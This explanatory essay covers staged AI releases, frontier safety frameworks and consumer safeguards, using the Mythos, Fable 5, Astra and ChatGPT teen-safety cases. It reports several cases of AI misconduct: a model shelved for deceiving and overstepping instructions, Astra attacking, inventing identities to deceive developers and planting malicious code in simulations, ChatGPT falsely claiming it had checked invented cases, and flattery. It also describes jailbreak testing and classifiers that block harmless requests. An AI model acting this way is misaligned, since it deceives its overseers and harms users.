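Releasing a product in steps makes it safer only if the company uses the time between them. Irene Solaiman led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman writes that the pauses are for watching malicious users and studying potential harms, and that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The gaps between GPT-2's releases were about three months. ChatGPT grew too quickly for a comparable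 pause, but its users gave OpenAI far more feedback per day. That feedback helps find offensive answers or a broken filter, but a harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, takes time to appear however many users there are.

It also matters who does the measuring, because a company has reason to prefer reassuring results. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommends audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. If the company decides, auditors may worry that it will cut them off for publishing unflattering results. The board would only choose the testers, so the company could still study usage data that no outsider has.

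The results of one stage also have to be able to stop the next. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the latest version could change its plan to release the full model, but it didn't say which findings would be bad enough. By November it had learned that extremists could customise GPT-2 and that its detector fell well short of the accuracy it had called for, and it released the full model. That may have been the right decision, since several other groups could already build such a model and larger ones had come out since August. But OpenAI also said it had kept to its original plan partly to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process", and that aim gave it a motive to finish the release.

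Brundage worries that the 2025 post shifts the burden of proof, so that the company will "just keep shipping" unless staff who want to delay a release have "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". OpenAI has sometimes stopped a deployment. In 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter its users, and in 2026 it paused its long-running model when only employees were using it. In both cases the company acted after something had gone wrong, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work, but that is too late for a harm that can't be reversed.

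### What a company can't take back

How much a company can undo depends on how it released the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* sets out six levels of access:

- fully closed, with no outside access
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, where people use the model through the developer's own website
- access through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model
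- downloadable, where anyone can copy the weights (the file of learned parameters)
- fully open, where the developer publishes the training data and code as well

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter overnight or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither for the copies that other people hold. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps and could not reverse any of them, only decide about the next one. A leak can also defeat a cautious plan. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later.

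Supporters of open release answer that published weights help defenders too. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that such models were the best tools available for detecting their own output, so withholding them slowed work on countermeasures. OpenAI gave the same reason for publishing the full model in November. The argument is good when the main danger is deception and the main defence is detection. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A developer that is unsure can begin with hosted access and publish the weights later, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published.

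Running a model privately doesn't make every mistake reversible either. OpenAI quickly took down the results its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but several people had already seen them and used the method in their own record-setting entries. That leak only revealed a better way to train a small language model.

Later research adds that availability is a poor measure of how widely people can use a system. *Beyond Release* (2025), by Solaiman and several colleagues, distinguishes release from access and describes access along three axes: resourcing (what it takes to run the system), usability (how much skill it requires) and utility (how well it serves people's purposes). *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, likewise treats openness as a matter of degree, since people without computing power or expertise may be unable to use a model even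 if it has an open licence.

A company that stages its releases only by a model's size or capability could miss a change that brings in many more users. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model that had finished training in early 2022, then released it through a free chat interface that anyone could use. Much of the change was in usability, and it brought in 100 million people.

One complaint is that a preview with hundreds of millions of users is in effect a full release. The usual reply is that rare failures appear only at scale. That justifies a large trial, but not an unlimited one. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of about 300,000 conversations has a 95% chance of producing it at least once. A few thousand volunteers could hold that many in a month or two. Failures a thousand times rarer would need a far larger trial. So would misuse by people who are both skilled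 and malicious, because they are few and unlikely to volunteer. Vendors can still keep a preview small, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

### Whether users read the label

The argument for labels is that vendors should tell people when they know a product is unfinished, and can do so with one word, such as "preview" or "beta". Developers and business customers may well act on the label, since they often have to check a product's terms before they build on it.

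A label can move the risk to ordinary users without reducing it, especially where the contract also disclaims responsibility. In 2023 a lawyer filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Some people blamed the lawyer, because every page of ChatGPT carried a warning that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, thought the warning plainly inadequate. It implied that errors were occasional, but ChatGPT had falsely told the user that it had double-checked one of the cases and that legal databases listed it.

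Willison proposed showing users specific warnings when they need them. Someone who asked for legal precedents would see a notice, separate from the answer, that ChatGPT was very likely to invent them. A company could write hundreds of such notices and use a second model to decide when to show each one, without retraining the chatbot. The label would then be a working safeguard that the company could improve from real use, much as iterative deployment is meant to work.

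Two months later Willison noticed that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had begun to show such warnings. When asked to summarise a web page that didn't exist, it displayed a notice that it couldn't visit links and might hallucinate, but still gave a confident summary of the page directly below the notice.

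## The view that safeguards should be a condition of release

A warning label does not stop someone who wants to use a model to cause harm. Many safety researchers want a stricter rule for the most dangerous capabilities: a company may not release a model until particular safeguards are ready and have passed tests. If companies followed this rule, the release lag for those safeguards could never be positive, because the capability could not be released before them.

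Most of the leading companies have accepted some version of this view in writing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies committed to it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

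### How a framework works

The company first describes a threat, such as an amateur making a biological weapon with a model's help. It then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model would seriously increase that threat, and tests new models against it. A model that crosses the threshold needs certain safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether they are good enough.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. According to the rule quoted by METR, OpenAI does not deploy such a model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards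 for a Critical model during development, because a model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous even before release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. One covers known types of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers new types. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors.

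Anthropic defines the last threshold, for automated research, more exactly than the others. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

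Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or exactly which safeguards the model will then need. Earlier editions of its policy listed the required controls for each level, which the company came to see as too rigid. It now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This lets the safeguards change as attacks change, but an argument is harder for outsiders to judge than a list is to check.

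| Step | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four: known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | High and Critical in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Test | Chosen at the time; results go into a Risk Report every three to six months | Evaluations designed to detect each threshold |
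| Safeguard | A company plan for each threshold, plus recommendations for the whole industry | High: before release. Critical: during development as well |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership; an internal advisory group approves the threat models |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report and any release plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

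### If competitors don't wait

Until February 2026, Anthropic made adequate safeguards a nearly absolute condition of release. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

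Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic treats the second, stricter set of measures as a goal and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful firms would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

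Anthropic has replaced the old promise with two conditional ones, which apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when a close competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to launch would be greatest.

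This resembles the middle range in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each company does best by copying the other. Two companies with Anthropic's policy could both wait, if each had good evidence that the other was waiting, or both launch, each using the other's launch to justify its own. Anthropic does make it harder for itself to launch on those grounds. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as risky, the board and the trust must approve the report, and the company must publish its comparison with competitors. It also says it might pause in cases the two promises don't cover.

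OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. The Decoder reported when the framework came out that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. People outside the company would probably struggle to check whether overall risk had increased.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of these documents. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations, their reasoning, and a suggested improvement for each score.

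Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, which is what a company would score if it matched the best company on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
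| Analysis and evaluation (thresholds) | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The ceiling is lowest for analysis, where the science is less mature.

The part of the benchmark most relevant to a release condition pairs a measurement of how dangerous the model is with a measurement of how well the safeguard works. For example, a hypothetical rule might require a model's filter to block 99% of requests for help with a difficult laboratory task if the model helps more than 20% of amateurs complete it. Such rules need a stated limit on acceptable risk, and every company scored below 25% on setting one. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, or wrote that they "may consider" a pause.

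A low score doesn't show that a company behaves badly, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments. A careful company with a short document would score poorly, and a careless one could score well by making promises it doesn't keep. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Aviation is a demanding comparison because airlines had decades of accidents to learn from. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after receiving its 34%, so the score may no longer describe the leading framework.

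### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

The clearest case of a company holding back a capability until its safeguard was ready began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

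Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix widely used software before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified in this case, partly because maintainers of Linux and other projects were already reporting a surge of real flaws found with AI.

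Anthropic said a wider release of a Mythos-class model would depend on better safeguards, which it would first launch with a less risky Opus model. As in iterative deployment, the plan relied on real traffic because filters need to be tested on it, but it ran the test on a model where a filter's failure would do less damage. Anthropic released two more Opus models, 4.7 and 4.8, before it released a Mythos-class model to the public.

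Anthropic was more cautious than its framework required when it set a condition on releasing Mythos. The framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its change log doesn't mention the company removing one after the February rewrite. But Anthropic described the condition only in general terms, as safeguards that could "detect and block the model’s most dangerous outputs", and outsiders had no way to tell how close the company was to meeting it.

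On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations were joining the project and said that the company and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards that a general release would need. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), internal and outside testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the safeguards must have existed in some form when Anthropic said it had yet to develop them. The company may have been waiting for the final test results.

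Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. There is no evidence that the filing affected the launch date, but readers would not have to wonder whether it did if Anthropic had published in April the standard its safeguards had to meet before release.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on the same day and use the same underlying model. Fable has classifiers that look for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier triggers, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers instead and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners.

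Before the launch, Anthropic's own staff, private testing firms, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. It also said that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and that it was relying on monitoring to catch those who used them. The classifiers still blocked too many harmless requests, and Anthropic had no clear timeline for a broader programme to give vetted users access to Mythos 5.

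Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The company couldn't check nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

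Whether Fable had met its condition depends on how serious the bypass was, and there was no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic and several partners have since begun to draft a standard. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. The standard would be more useful before a launch than after, because a company could say in advance which score would prevent a release.

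### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI reached a similar point on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and write exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general instruction. Astra was not one of the models that had hacked Hugging Face.

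The framework left open much of how OpenAI would respond to a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had criticized the company for not yet having worked out a response. OpenAI therefore developed a good part of it in August, when it already had the model, Astra, in its laboratories. It stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools.

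The new rules required extra computing power and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. The company had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said it would revise the framework to match the new rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked that decision to both the Hugging Face breach and Astra.

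On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was rated Critical, the company's first such rating. Two days later, it began a phased release of the model as GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The release began 27 days after the first warning. The framework changed what OpenAI did in those weeks, but the company was writing the condition for release while trying to meet it.

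On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.1 was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

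The failures were in alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how the company tests for this. One group of tests checks whether a model respects warnings and restrictions, and another checks whether it is honest with users when, for example, its search tool is broken.

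In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that OpenAI didn't explain what staying within scope and authorisation meant in its tests. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Deception also isn't one of the framework's three categories. The threshold that GPT-6.1 failed to meet may have come from the stricter alignment requirements that OpenAI announced in August, but the public can't see where it was set.

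The decision is still good evidence that a company can hold back a finished model. It came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. No law required it, although OpenAI was under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face attack. Jackson expected some people to call it a publicity stunt but doubted that it was one, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

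OpenAI did not apply the same caution to GPT-6 Astra, which it was already selling. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than previous OpenAI models. In those simulations, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, if OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 for overstepping its instructions, it had reason to re-examine Astra too.

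On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and Astra also rated High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). On the same day OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section on a form of deception. OpenAI had said in September that it would keep using GPT-6.1's base model for later versions while it worked on the failings.

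Seven weeks is a short time to fix a tendency to deceive. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause, and had asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

### Safeguards that block too much

A common complaint about these releases is that the safeguards were too strict, and Anthropic agrees. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

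The reason was partly speed. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that some harmless requests would be blocked at first, but that the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". A precise filter takes longer to build than a blunt one, so a company that has promised to wait for a safeguard but is in a hurry will tend to launch with a blunt one, and some users will have harmless requests blocked.

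Anthropic's early figures suggested that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any switch to Opus 4.8, but the switches affected some users far more than others. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a biochemist saw the notice constantly while a novelist might never see it. Fable cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and these scientists got little of the extra benefit.

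In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Penn said Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and the company expected the mistakes to decline. They increased at first because the classifier Anthropic added to satisfy the government flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic admitted when it brought Fable back. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique had mostly produced ordinary defensive work, so the classifier inconvenienced programmers to guard against something the company considered minor.

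The harm to defenders is more serious, because their work looks so much like an attacker's. A security engineer must find a flaw before fixing it, and often must write an exploit to prove the flaw is real. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 had access then or were about to get it. The first 50 or so partners with access had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI said its stricter cyber safeguards might hamper some vulnerability research and security testing.

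Trusted access is the usual remedy, but vetting is slow and favours large, well-known organisations over the sole maintainer of a small open-source library. The benefit of restricting access is also temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and defenders still waiting for access by then will have lost their head start.

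Strict filters can still be justified, because a company can loosen a filter in an afternoon but can't undo an attack on a hospital. The complaint about them is strongest where the blocked help is available elsewhere, because a filter then inconveniences honest users without stopping malicious ones. It is weakest for new biological threats, where a mistake may be impossible to correct.

### Who decides that the condition is met

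The main weakness of a release condition is that the company writes it, judges whether the condition has been met, and can change it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It records the changes in a public log, and several of them added checks, such as letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review.

Some companies have changed the thresholds that trigger safeguards. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross its automated research threshold if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. The company reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which is sensible enough. But AI could then take over a large part of the research at Anthropic without triggering the strictest safeguards.

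Anthropic also has discretion over outside checks. Unless the trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic has to arrange one only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has passed the threshold, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the omissions are important. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. Companies also interpret their own frameworks, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. California can now fine developers for breaking their frameworks, but developers still write the frameworks themselves.

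Jackson praised OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 but said that relying on any private company for such decisions was "negligent and naive". Several academics who responded through the Science Media Centre also welcomed the decision and asked for independent oversight or regulation. A government regulator would not lose customers by delaying a model. It could also hold every developer to the same condition, which would remove Anthropic's reason for making its promises depend on its rivals.

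The Fable order was a poor example of how to make safeguards a condition of release. It reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, took effect at once and gave no details of the security concern. It also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5, and some partners outside the United States were still waiting for access when Fable returned. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. When the order ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), which is a different test from whether an attacker can misuse the model.

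## Do safeguards arrive later in consumer products?

The frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI applied to Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra cover dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They don't cover most of the harms a consumer product can cause, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts or an image tool making a fake nude of a classmate. Companies have mostly set their own timetables for safeguards against these harms, and some of the best-known safeguards reached users years after the products did.

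The table lists products that caused a public scandal and, in the last two rows, features that a company held back.

| Product | Capability launched | Incident or complaint | Safeguard launched | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 | 34 months |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Age prediction, 20 January 2026 | 38 months |
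| Character.AI | September 2022 | Florida lawsuit, October 2024 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | 38 months |
| Grok Imagine | August 2025 | Sexualised edits of real people's photos, from late December 2025 | Limits on editing, January 2026 | About 5 months |
| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | Videos of Martin Luther King Jr., October 2025 | Opt-out for the estates of dead people, 16 October 2025 | 16 days |
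| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | Complaints of flattery, within days | Rollback, 28 April 2025 | 3 days |
| Microsoft Recall | April 2025 (planned for June 2024) | Security researchers' warnings, May and June 2024 | Encryption and sign-in check, April 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT adult mode | No launch date as of September 2026 | None | Age prediction, 20 January 2026 | Negative, if it launches |

Safeguards sometimes arrive long after a product launches, and they often follow publicity. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 months after it launched ChatGPT, but only 34 days after the Raine family sued. After the Florida lawsuit, Character.AI added some smaller protections but took 13 months to close its main feature to minors.

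The table can't show how common long lags are, since the first six rows are there because something went wrong and journalists wrote about it.

The starting dates are also debatable. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, so the 34-month lag is measured from the release of an unfinished product. Counting from January 2023, when ChatGPT passed 100 million users, shortens the lag by only about two months. The starting date matters more for Grok. In late December 2025, the social network X, where many people use Grok, added a button for editing photos posted by others. Counting from then shortens the lag from five months to a few weeks.

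A release lag also measures only how long a safeguard was missing. If a safeguard existed from the start but failed, the lag is zero, no matter how much harm followed. The Raine case involves both problems.

### ChatGPT before and after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents, Matt and Maria, allege that ChatGPT helped him do it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI already had safeguards against this. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, says that since early 2023 the company had trained its models to refuse self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. Classifiers also blocked some answers that got past the training.

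OpenAI admitted that this protection, though already in place, could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages. The existing classifiers also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

ChatGPT lacked other safeguards. It asked new users for a birthday but did not check it, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. In that test, fake teenage accounts mentioned their age, weight and intentions, and the chatbot still answered them. Parents couldn't link their account to a child's or receive an alert. An alert matters most when the model's training has stopped working, because it gives someone else a chance to step in.

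On 26 August OpenAI promised parental controls "soon". A week later it promised them within a month (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025), and it released them on 29 September. OpenAI says parents who link accounts can set quiet hours, turn off voice, memory and image generation, and receive an alert if their child seems to be in acute distress (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Software flags the conversation, and a small team of trained people reviews it before contacting the parent.

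Most of these controls required no advance in AI. Phones and streaming services had offered time limits and content settings for years, so OpenAI could have anticipated that parents might want them without first observing how teenagers used ChatGPT. If the competition argument is right, we would expect a simple safeguard like this to appear a month after a lawsuit. OpenAI wrote on 2 September that the work had "already been underway", which is plausible, since a month is a short time to build an alert system and train reviewers. But that doesn't explain why none of the controls had appeared in the previous 33 months.

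Age prediction is a better example of a safeguard that benefits from real use. OpenAI announced it on 16 September in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and began the rollout four months later. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the account's age, the times of day it is active, its usage patterns and the user's stated age. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that deployment helps OpenAI learn which of these signals improve accuracy. That fits the case for iterative deployment, though OpenAI already had years of usage data by 2025.

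OpenAI also repaired the safeguard that had failed. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of the company's standards after the update. In May 2026, more than eight months after OpenAI admitted the problem with long conversations, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a further fix. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use when a later request looks harmless on its own. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

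In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. These figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. They also come from OpenAI's own deliberately difficult tests.

The courts haven't settled what OpenAI owes the families suing it over deaths. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had combined several mental health cases into one proceeding. In December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, families still didn't know whether the law could hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, and many of their accusations resembled those Meta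 had recently settled, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### Independent tests of the teen controls

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, advised OpenAI on its parental controls, and one of the nonprofit's directors called them "a good starting point". Less than a month after the controls launched, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. It credited the chatbot with better guardrails but advised teenagers not to use it for mental health support.

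The largest test concerned ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. It is a set of prompts, filters and settings that ChatGPT applies to users known or suspected to be aged 13 to 17, rather than a separate app. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger protection by default, parental alerts about eating disorders, and reminders to take breaks. The eating disorder alerts went live on 10 September, 23 days after the announcement, and some other features took more than four weeks. A parent who read the announcement in August could easily have believed that a protection was already running when it wasn't.

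Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports tests of ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, before the launch, and repeat tests with the same prompts afterward. Testers used more than 4,000 prompts across the two periods. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts should lead ChatGPT to recommend a crisis resource. Testers ran those 201 on accounts of 13-year-olds linked to a parent.

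| What ChatGPT did on the 201 crisis prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, too few to show that the teen version performed worse overall. More importantly, ChatGPT missed the testers' 95% standard both times. Hotline referrals fell more, and the change varied widely by topic. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts.

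Replies had also become about half as long, which may partly explain why fewer included a phone number. On matched prompts, their average reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth. ChatGPT also asked fewer safety questions, such as whether the user felt faint.

The testers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teen settings from the effect of changes to the underlying model between July and September. For example, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during the second period. They tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area and didn't measure how closely their scorers agreed.

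To check whether parental alerts worked, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. Every conversation included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

The longer tests did produce four alerts. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two arrived after the launch, within an hour of testing on those topics. The researchers suspect that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, which would leave out a teenager who has a first crisis after months of asking about homework. Four alerts are too few to establish this. OpenAI told the researchers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some accounts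 that produced no alert had been linked for longer, so this doesn't explain every failure. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a separate test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations.

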